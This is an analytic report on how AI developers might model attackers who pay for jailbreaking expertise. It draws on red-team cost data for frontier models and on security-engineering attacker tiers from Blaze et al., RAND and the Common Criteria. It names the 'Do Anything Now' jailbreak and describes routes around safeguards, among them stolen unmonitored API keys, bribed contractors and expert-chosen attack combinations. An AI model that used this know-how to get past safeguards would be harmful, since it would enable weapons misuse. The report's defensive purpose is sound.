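# Threat modeling AI misuse when attackers can pay for expertise

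## What does it mean to buy the skill to break AI safeguards?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm, for example by designing a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Companies that build large AI models try to prevent it with safeguards, which are any measures they put on or around a model to stop harmful use. Getting past a good safeguard takes skill that few people have, and many safeguards depend on that skill being rare. It is an open question whether they should, because an attacker who lacks the skill may be able to pay someone who has it.

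Two attackers might both want a model's help with a biological weapon. One is alone, has never tried to get past a safeguard, and has only evenings and some savings to put into it. The other is an organization that can pay five specialists to work forty hours a week for six months, or about 5,200 hours in total. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that a defense built by the AI company Anthropic had withstood 1,700 hours of testing by January 2026 without anyone finding a reusable way through. The specialists would put in roughly three times as many hours, so a safeguard that stops the lone attacker might not stop them.

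### Safeguards, jailbreaks and threat models

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Developers also run classifiers, which are separate models that check user inputs, the main model's outputs or its internal signals, and block whatever they classify as harmful. In addition, developers monitor use after the fact, ban accounts and check who their customers are. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this layering defense in depth. If one layer fails, another may still catch the request.

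A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Early jailbreaks were simple. Users of the first ChatGPT could get an answer to almost any forbidden question by adding a block of text called "Do Anything Now".

That text was a universal jailbreak, one that an attacker can reuse on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry. Reuse matters because a weapons project raises many questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Researchers define "universal" differently. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter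 definition, under which the response must match what unrestricted access would provide. A jailbreak can meet the first definition and fail the second, which makes counts of universal jailbreaks from different studies hard to compare.

Calling a finding a jailbreak can have large consequences. In June 2026, within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic called the finding narrow and non-universal. The Commerce Department still barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off public access until it redeployed Fable 5.

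Developers look for such holes themselves with red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission. Whom a red team should imitate depends on the threat model, which states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which attacks the defense must withstand. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, read the safety policies of twelve developers and found that many leave the attacker vague or unstated. The AI company Magic has one of the more exact policies, in which the hypothetical attacker is a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in computing on an attack.

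Zhang would describe every attacker by six attributes, among them technical sophistication, domain knowledge, money and time. Separating the attributes makes a profile easier to check, but it can hide the fact that an attacker can use one to get another. For example, an undergraduate with a million dollars could use some of it to hire someone more skilled.

### Two kinds of expertise

Jailbreaking expertise is skill at getting past a model's safeguards. Domain expertise is skill in the harmful task itself, such as virology, rocket guidance or writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Anthropic's draft scale for grading the severity of cyber jailbreaks separates the two. One score reflects how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and whether it would help security experts or only novices. Another, which can be high when the first is low and vice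 versa, reflects how much skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.

AI safeguards can still block people who have domain expertise. In May 2026 a scientist asked Anthropic's model Claude to help draft a grant proposal for work that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. The scientist presumably knew some virology, but Anthropic blocked the request, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The project may not have been intended to make a weapon, since Anthropic was unsure of the aims of the researchers it blocked, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

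Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen who got further. They used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for rockets and missiles, working with hardware they already understood. Safeguards blocked many of their requests but missed others. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Attackers like these probably have the most to gain from hiring a jailbreaker, because they can already judge and use the model's answers.

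Skilled jailbreakers who know no chemistry may not notice that an answer is wrong unless a grader or a chemist checks it. Anthropic ran a public challenge on an early version of its classifiers, in which red-teamers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight, after an average of 50 hours' work. A grader, which a real attacker would lack, scored their answers for correctness, and they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback on the sixth question.

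The more a jailbreak degrades a model's answers, the more often they will be wrong. In the challenge, jailbroken answers scored below those of an unguarded model on seven of the eight questions, although Anthropic thinks this is largely because contestants moved on as soon as an answer passed. More recently, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the accuracy loss shrinks as models become more capable, and that one automated attack caused almost none. A buyer with such an attack would need less domain expertise to catch errors, but would still need the hands-on skill the harmful task requires.

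### What money buys

An attacker with money can buy a finished jailbreak, expert labor, computing power and queries, or access. A safeguard that makes one of these expensive may leave the others cheap.

A finished jailbreak requires the least from its buyer, but it can stop working soon after the developer learns of it. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $26,000 to report universal jailbreaks, and wrote in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning of a weakness. Partly for this reason, Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would get a good jailbreak on the black market. Someone would have to find the jailbreak well before the bounty hunters did and sell it only to people who would not report it. The attacker would have to be one of those buyers and accept the risk that the purchase would expose them.

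Hiring experts gets around some of this, because a team can keep its work private and look for a new way in when the developer closes the old one. Most of the expense is then the fixed cost of developing an attack, and the marginal cost of each further use may be small.

An attacker with computing power and queries can try a great many attacks automatically, which can replace skill up to a point. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared random search with expertise in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking. They built attacks from a pool of known components, 1,000 by random combination and 500 with experts choosing the combinations, and ran them against four models. On xAI's Grok 4.5, random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the experts produced 385. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Expertise raised the success rate per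 attempt about twelvefold on Grok and about 26-fold on Gemini, mostly because the experts further exploited weaknesses that random search had already found.

Neither approach found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and a team with six months would presumably spend much of its time on such attacks.

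An attacker with the right access may not need a jailbreak. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use models without the real-time classifiers, so anyone who steals or buys such a customer's API key (the code that lets software use an account) avoids the classifiers too. Even a key without that exemption hides the attacker's identity. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from their victims and used one of the keys to run further attacks for about three weeks.

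Attackers can also buy access from insiders. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms. An attacker who bribed one of them could have avoided those classifiers without any jailbreaking skill.

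### The argument under test

The case for designing safeguards with hired skill in mind runs like this:

1. Some safeguards depend on jailbreaking skill being scarce.
2. Attackers can buy that skill.
3. Some dangerous actors can afford it.
4. Buying it serves those actors better than their alternatives do.
5. So developers should design safeguards for attackers who have it.

The first four premises are claims of fact. The fifth is a recommendation, and a person could accept the other four and still reject it.

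Evidence for premise 1 comes from how developers and testers decide that a safeguard is good enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK government's AI Security Institute favors measuring the effort an attacker needs to evade safeguards, then asking whether that effort would deter attackers. In a worked example by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer claims that its model could add to the risk only by helping novices, defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer then tests its safeguards with red-teamers who are, on average, more competent than those novices. This argument depends on attackers lacking skill and money, so it doesn't cover a well-funded group that hires experts. Similarly, on Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores zero for discoverability. The premise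 says "some" because identity checks don't depend on a shortage of jailbreakers for their strength.

Premise 2 is about markets, so the relevant facts are what sellers on criminal forums actually deliver, what lawful employers and bounty programs pay, and how much expert time an attack takes. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. If experts are willing to sell their time, those hours can be converted into a price. The premise would be less plausible if most of what is sold were fake, or if experts turned attackers away.

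Supporting premise 3 requires an actor's budget, the cost of the attack, and some sign that the actor intends harm. Security engineers already rank attackers by resources. On intent, Anthropic cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judges that several states likely maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs. This is evidence that those states have the means and motive to cause harm, but not that they are interested in jailbreaks.

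Under Premise 4, a jailbreak is worth the difference between what the guarded model can do and what the attacker could do without it, for as long as the jailbreak keeps working. One alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Bengio and colleagues put such models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. Another is a closed model with weaker safeguards, and a third is to hire a virologist or an exploit writer. Attackers' behavior after a refusal is useful evidence about these alternatives. The researchers behind the chikungunya proposal used a platform that automatically sent rejected prompts to another company's model. A China-based researcher who built electronic-warfare software with Claude ran a self-hosted model alongside it.

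Premise 5 can be false even if the other four are true. It also requires a safeguard that works against hired experts and that ordinary users can tolerate. Only tests against skilled, well-paid and patient attackers can show that it works. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries, including those from people doing ordinary research, because it was concerned that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like such research.

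## How does security engineering rank attackers by budget?

Designers of ciphers, smartcards and military networks have to decide which attackers to defend against. Since the early 1990s, several have ranked attackers by capability, often giving each kind a budget. These rankings are the obvious place to start on premise 3, that some dangerous actors can afford jailbreaking skill, although nobody wrote them with jailbreaks in mind.

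### A price list for breaking ciphers

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret string of bits called a key. Someone without the key can try every possible key until one works, which is called brute force. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, calculated how much this would cost attackers with different budgets. The two most important key lengths at the time were 40 bits, the general US limit for exported mass-market software, and 56 bits, the length used by the US government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES).

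A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, so an attacker finds the right one after 2^39 attempts on average. A card with a programmable chip cost about $400 and could test 30 million keys a second, so it needed about five hours per key. Over three years of continuous use, the card would find roughly 5,000 keys, at eight cents each. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long, or 38 years, and costs about $5,000.

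Blaze and colleagues repeated the calculation for five types of attacker. The richer attackers can commission custom chips, which are far faster per dollar but only worth designing if many are made.

| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | Time to find a 40-bit key | Time to find a 56-bit key | Key length needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | Almost none | Scavenged computer time | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 bits |
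| Lone hacker | $400 | Programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

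Custom chips cut the cost of recovering a 56-bit key from $5,000 to $38. The cost per key is the same for a corporate department as for an intelligence agency with a thousand times the budget. Past a certain point, more money buys speed and volume but doesn't make each key cheaper. Blaze and colleagues thought spending $300 million would be hard to justify for a single target but quite reasonable against a cipher used all over the world. They noted that this was less than the US had spent on a ship to salvage one Russian submarine. A universal jailbreak can justify a large fixed cost for the same reason as a widely used cipher, because the cost is spread over many targets.

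Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use. They added about 14 bits to cover 20 years of cheaper computing and rounded the total to 90. In effect, they told everyone to plan for an attack by an intelligence agency, even people no agency would bother to attack. This advice was practical because strong encryption needs hardly more computing than weak encryption. AI developers can't follow it as easily, because a stricter safeguard usually blocks more legitimate work.

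### Classes and tiers

In a 1991 description of IBM's security products, Abraham and colleagues sorted attackers into three classes, which Anderson and Kuhn (1996) reproduce in *Tamper Resistance*. Class I consists of clever outsiders, who may be very intelligent but often know too little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. Class II consists of knowledgeable insiders, who have specialized training and potential access to most of the system. Class III consists of funded organizations that can assemble teams of specialists with complementary skills, and may use Class II attackers as part of the team. The 1991 classification therefore already included attackers who can use money to hire expertise.

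Anderson and Kuhn also give reasons to doubt that attackers stay in their class. Amateurs and students had extracted working chips from smartcards using $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy. More advanced attacks required a focused ion beam workstation, which costs several million dollars, but attackers on a low budget could rent time on one from a semiconductor company. Some students used university laboratories for their projects. A designer who considered only what a Class I attacker could afford to own would have missed all of these attackers.

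The US military's ranking is finer. In the Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a task force of Pentagon advisers put attackers into six tiers:

- Tiers I and II exploit known flaws. Tier I attackers rely on code that others wrote, while Tier II attackers can build their own tools.
- Tiers III and IV discover new flaws. What mainly separates them is scale, because Tier IV consists of large, well-organized teams working for criminals or states.
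- Tiers V and VI create flaws in systems that were otherwise well protected, and can invest billions of dollars and years of work in doing so. Tier VI states can also combine hacking with spies, bribery and physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

The task force used Soviet intelligence as its example of the top tiers. Between 1976 and 1984, the Soviets got 16 bugged IBM typewriters into US diplomatic missions in Moscow and Leningrad, where they transmitted nearly every keystroke to a listening post. The Americans found out only because an allied service tipped them off, and even then about 25 engineers had to work six days a week to find the modification.

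Attackers at the bottom of the ranking could already buy skill. The Defense Science Board put the price of a ready-made attack toolkit at $40 to $4,000. Google's security engineers note that, for a small fee, anyone can buy software that takes over a phone they are holding. Against attackers at the top, the board's task force thought full technical defense was impossible and recommended deterrence instead. AI developers could divide attackers in the same way and leave the top tiers to governments.

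### RAND's five levels

The ranking closest to AI comes from RAND, a nonprofit US research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) asked how a company could stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. After consulting experts, RAND defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with a maximum budget for a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions for the theft of research ideas.

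| Level | Staff and skill | Time | Budget | What the attacker already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
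| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

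RAND matches each level of attacker with a security level, SL1 to SL5, at which a system can probably stop most operations by such attackers. Each security level adds to the one below. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication. At SL2, the company keeps model weights only on servers and pays outsiders to report flaws. SL3 adds a program against insider threats, two independent layers of security, and tests by an elite outside red team with access to the design and code. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system, and nobody may bring a device near it. For SL5, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities with strictly one-way data links.

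The hypothetical team of five specialists working for six months is within OC3's limits on staff and time. OC3's million dollars would pay for their 5,200 hours at about $190 an hour. At that rate, OC2's $10,000 would pay for 52 hours, a little over a week of one person's time. If jailbreaking experts charge similar rates, OC3 attackers can afford a serious team but OC2 attackers can't.

The budgets are harder to interpret at higher levels. OC4's $10 million, divided among 100 people for a year, is $100,000 each, which is roughly a salary. That doesn't include the infrastructure, the legal cover or the ability to intercept communications, which RAND doesn't price.

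RAND's scale also needs care when applied to jailbreaks, because RAND explicitly excluded the misuse of legitimate access from its study, and a jailbreaker usually starts with an ordinary account. The figures for staff, time and money still apply reasonably well, but the ratings of which attacks are feasible at each level do not. The scale also combines funding, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into a single ranking, which assumes that an attacker at one level can do everything attackers at lower levels can. A wealthy group with no hackers doesn't fit any level until it hires some.

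### Turning effort into points

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, includes a method for scoring attacks rather than sorting attackers into tiers. Evaluators look for weaknesses in a product and rate how hard each would be to exploit, using five factors (Common Criteria, 2022): the time the attack takes, the expertise it needs, the knowledge of the product it needs, the opportunity to access the product, and the equipment. Each factor earns points from a fixed table, and the total is the attack potential an attacker must have to exploit the weakness.

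| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0, one week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
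| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

The total falls into one of five bands. A product counts as resistant to attackers in the bands below the easiest attack on it.

| Total points | Attack potential needed | The product resists attackers up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | No rating |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
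| 20 to 24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

The customer chooses in advance how much resistance a product must have. At the second-strictest level of testing, the product fails if an attacker with less than High attack potential can exploit any weakness in it. Evaluators don't have to look for attacks harder than the chosen level covers, but they report any they find as residual vulnerabilities. FMV, the Swedish agency that certifies products under the standard, asks only for those in the next band of attack potential above that level.

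An attacker can use money to change the five factors, although money is not one of them. Suppose an evaluator used the factors to score a jailbreak of an AI model, which the standard was never intended for. This hypothetical attack needs 800 hours of skilled work, only public information and an ordinary computer, and opportunity is unlimited because the developer doesn't monitor accounts. One specialist working alone could finish in 20 weeks, learning the necessary chemistry along the way. A buyer could instead hire five people, including a chemist and a machine-learning engineer, who would finish in four weeks.

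| Factor | One specialist, 20 weeks | Hired team of five, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 15 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 (High) | 12 (Enhanced-Basic) |

Hiring the team adds two points for expertise and removes 11 for time. The safeguard passes the second-strictest level if the evaluator considers only the lone specialist, but fails by two bands against the team. Under the standard's methodology, when attackers could swap expertise for time or equipment, evaluators score each version of the attack separately and keep the lowest total, so the safeguard's official score would be 12.

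Either version costs $120,000 at $150 an hour. The team finishes earlier, but only if the work can be divided among five people. Even if coordination problems tripled the team's time to 12 weeks, the total would be 18, which is Moderate and still a fail. The team would have to take more than three months to score as high as the specialist.

Changing the window of opportunity has a larger effect. If the developer banned suspicious accounts and the team had to keep finding new ones, an evaluator might rate the window as difficult. That would add ten points and raise the four-week attack from 12 to 22, back into the High band, even though the team's expertise hasn't changed. This suggests that developers worried about hired experts should carefully consider safeguards that limit opportunity, although attackers may be able to buy accounts too.

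One known gap in the method is that, since version 3.1, the Common Criteria has combined the effort of finding an attack with the effort of using it. Guidance for some kinds of hardware, such as JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, keeps the two apart because using an attack can become much easier, for example once someone publishes a script. ENISA (2025), the EU's cybersecurity agency, has made scoring rules for these devices binding under the EU's certification scheme. The separation seems essential for jailbreaks, because the 12 points in the example apply to whoever finds the jailbreak, and the score for someone who receives it afterwards might be close to zero.

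O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists more problems from the viewpoint of an industry body for secure chips. Its evaluators use the smartcard version of the method, which has different points and stricter bands and suits physical attacks on a single card better than remote attacks on software. It also doesn't really handle attacks with several parts. O'Donoghue cites an attack that combined four flaws to break into a secure area of Qualcomm's phone chips. Finding any one of them would earn only six to eight points, but successful attacks of this kind are rare because most flaws turn out to be useless and attackers have to chain the others together. Many jailbreaks also combine techniques, so scoring each part separately would make a safeguard look weaker than it is.

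O'Donoghue also lists agentic AI as a new topic under the time factor, presumably because software agents could do some of the searching. If they can, an attacker could shorten an attack by renting computers instead of hiring four more people.

### Cost to break

A safeguard rated in points is hard to compare with a budget. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) argued for measuring a system's security by the monetary cost of breaking into it. He was concerned that software developers neglected security because customers could not measure it, so a more secure product had no advantage in the market. He thought the cost to break could provide such a measure from the start of testing until the product's retirement.

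One way to estimate the cost of breaking a system is to offer a reward for a break and raise it until somebody collects. Lie and Satyanarayanan, in *Quantifying the Strength of Security Systems*, similarly proposed using public challenges to compare systems. Both approaches depend on who takes part. If the best attackers stay away, perhaps because they can earn more elsewhere, the estimate will be too high.

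An estimate of the cost to break a system also needs a date, because that cost can fall over time. When the US government proposed DES in 1975, critics estimated that about $20 million would buy a machine able to find one key a day. By late 1995, Blaze and colleagues estimated that $300,000 would buy a machine able to find a key in three hours.

Even a correct and current cost figure leaves out how long an attack takes and whether it is worth the money. In the example, breaking the system costs the lone specialist and the hired team the same, but the specialist may never finish if the developer replaces its classifiers every two months. An attacker may also be able to afford an attack that isn't worthwhile. Blaze and colleagues calculated that an agency with $300 million could find a 75-bit key in 70 days, at a cost of $19 million per key. They considered a key of that length safe enough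 for most purposes, since very few secrets are worth $19 million to a thief. An AI developer could reason the same way about a jailbreak that costs more than hiring a virologist (see premise 4).

### Where budget is a poor guide

In a brute-force search, an attacker who buys twice as many chips can find the key in half the time. Few other attacks speed up in proportion to spending. Recruiting a spy inside a company, or getting one hired there, can take years however much the attacker pays. RAND describes OC5 attackers as relying on access developed over decades, so a billionaire who started today would have an OC5 budget but few of the other attributes in that row of the table.

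Secrecy gets harder as an operation grows, because every person an attacker hires might talk, report the job or turn out to be working for the police. The Defense Science Board observed that capable states use the simplest method that will work, and hide among ordinary criminals to avoid exposing their best techniques. A developer who sees a crude jailbreak therefore can't conclude that the attacker is poorly funded.

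An attacker's budget can overstate or understate the expertise they can recruit. Some experts will presumably refuse to help with a weapon at any price, and people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art mostly work for institutions that don't hire them out. But an attacker who finds the right insider may need very little money. RAND puts a disgruntled senior researcher at the same level as a criminal syndicate with a million dollars because defending against either takes similar investment. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which methods of stealing research ideas were feasible, the experts rated human intelligence threats, which include bribery and extortion, as highly feasible at all five levels, even for OC1 attackers with $1,000.

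States have powers that aren't for sale, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, and they pay less than other attackers for capabilities that are. RAND warns against assuming an attack is out of reach because, say, a way to take over the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that has already built its teams and tools pays only the marginal cost of using them again, which is much lower. The Defense Science Board noted that when states use criminal groups or other organizations as proxies, a middle-tier group gains capabilities from a higher tier. The group's own budget would then badly understate the threat.

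Budget is least informative about insiders, states and their proxies, and most informative about groups that have to buy everything they need at market prices. Most criminal gangs, terrorist groups and companies would be in this position. Hiring a jailbreaker would also make the most difference to them, since a state with its own experts has less need to hire one.

### Why a safeguard's price has to be found by trying

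Blaze and colleagues calculated their table from the number of keys, the speed of a chip and its price, without having to break any keys. Brute force always works eventually, so their figures are an upper limit on what an attacker has to spend. They are also a lower limit only if the cipher has no shortcut, and Blaze and colleagues admitted that cryptographers would call this assumption "rash", since nobody can tell by inspecting a cipher whether it has one. The confidence that DES had no serious shortcut came from two decades of public study by experts, so judgments of a cipher's strength also depend partly on failed attempts to break it.

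Someone attacking a cipher by brute force is looking for one key among a known number, which sets an upper limit on the work. AI safeguards have no such known limit, because many different inputs might jailbreak a model, and nobody knows how many or how common they are among all the things a person could type. Success is also harder to recognize, because a jailbroken answer can be half right, while a key either unscrambles the message or doesn't. A cipher's designer can add ten bits to the key and know that brute force will take about a thousand times as long, but no AI developer can change a classifier and know in advance how much harder the attacker's job has become.

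That leaves testing, and negative test results are weaker evidence than they look. The Anthropic defense, for example, had withstood 1,700 hours of testing. If we assume for simplicity that skilled testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). When T is 1,700, that chance is still just above 5% at a rate of one jailbreak per 570 hours, so by the usual statistical standard the result doesn't rule out that rate or any lower one. At one per 570 hours, the team of five could expect to find about nine jailbreaks in its 5,200 hours.

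The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but showing this takes a lot of testing. To show by the same standard that the team had less than a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the developer would need testers to spend about 148,000 hours without finding one. That is 28 times the team's own effort, or about 70 years of full-time work for one person. Commercial red teams rarely get close to that much time.

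The constant rate is unrealistic. Attackers learn as they go, so a team's last thousand hours are probably more productive than its first. But easy jailbreaks tend to turn up early, and developers fix them, which makes the next one harder to find. Each fix also changes the safeguard, so the developer has to decide how many of the earlier hours of testing still count.

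## How much does it cost to break a frontier model's safeguards?

Testers have measured the expert hours, queries and dollars needed to break AI safeguards. Their results range from ten minutes of one person's time to thousands of hours spread over many people. This range partly reflects how well developers defend their models and partly how much skill and equipment the testers had built up before they started counting.

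### Expert hours

The rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours comes from two tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both on biological misuse. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a publicly known jailbreak still worked on the earlier model, so the tester only had to find it and apply it. On the later model, the tester had to develop a new one. At $150 an hour, the rate in the earlier Common Criteria example, the price rose from $25 to a little over $1,000, which most people with a job could still afford. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours, and an attacker would pay an expert to avoid that extra time.

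Seven hours was near the top of the range at the time. Davies, who works on UK AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times for recent models from different companies ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. He calls hours "a pretty rough metric", but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. He attributes them to how much each company invested in safeguards, since more capable models are only slightly harder to break. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, general capability explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

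The largest investment with published results is probably Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with weapons. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports one fully successful attack by humans in more than 3,700 hours of red-teaming on the original version. (The four people who completed Anthropic's public challenge could use a different trick for each question.) At $150 an hour, 3,700 hours cost $555,000, but one success is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Assuming a constant average success rate, as in the earlier calculation, the 95% confidence interval is one success per 660 to 146,000 hours, or about $100,000 to $22 million per jailbreak.

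Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours trying to break the 2026 successor's safeguards and made 198,000 attempts without success, according to CNAS. They averaged almost two attempts a minute, so they presumably automated some of the work. The result implies, with 95% confidence, that breaking the safeguards would cost more than roughly $85,000. It doesn't show that the successor is stronger than the original, because the successor was tested for less than half as long.

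UK AISI has jailbroken other recent systems much more quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak that took UK AISI six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step agentic requests. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check the final version because OpenAI had misconfigured the copy it provided. CNAS reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days.

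| Target | Expert time | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in UK AISI's comparison, biology | 10 minutes | $25 |
| Later model in UK AISI's comparison, biology | Over 7 hours | Over $1,050 |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | 6 hours | $900 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, original version | One success in 3,700 hours | $555,000 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 version | No success in 1,700 hours | More than $85,000 |

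### Why some testers need so few hours

Anthropic said that bounty hunters had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to HEAL Security, a cybersecurity news service. But UK AISI found a jailbreak within hours, although it may not have met the same definition of universal. There was also a public dispute over what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, announced within days of the launch that he had bypassed the safeguards, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

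UK AISI's testers can also have far better access than an outsider. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards for earlier tests, along with models that had some guardrails removed and internal policy guidance. They could also read the reasoning of the monitoring models that screened their requests. OpenAI switched off some mitigations and enforcement so that they could attack one component at a time. A criminal with an ordinary account has none of these advantages and would probably need several times as long.

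UK AISI's red team had been developing attacks for about two years when it tested GPT-5.5, and the six hours don't include that work. They measure how long one more jailbreak takes people who already know how to make them. A buyer who could hire such people would be paying for roughly that time, so a low figure for experts should worry developers even when novices would take months.

### FAR.AI's test of four models

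The results of FAR.AI's July 2026 test are easier to compare across companies because Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on every model. They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Outside specialists reviewed the more technical half of the requests.

The 1,000 random and 500 expert attacks drew on a pool of 67 components, which allowed more than 100 million valid combinations. One experienced red-teamer assembled all the expert attacks. Testers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

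| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human judgments on 600 responses, the graders missed 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly accepted only 2% of the failures. However, the graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

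### What the expert added

An attacker choosing attacks at random would try about 16 on Grok, or 56 on Gemini, before finding a universal jailbreak. The expert red-teamer needed one or two on either model, and their jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

Evidence from Grok and Gemini suggests that the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of model and domain for these two models, Timm and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the average success rates of random and expert attacks, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Most of the improvement came from selection, as the expert relied on a few effective components and left out those that added nothing or made an attack worse.

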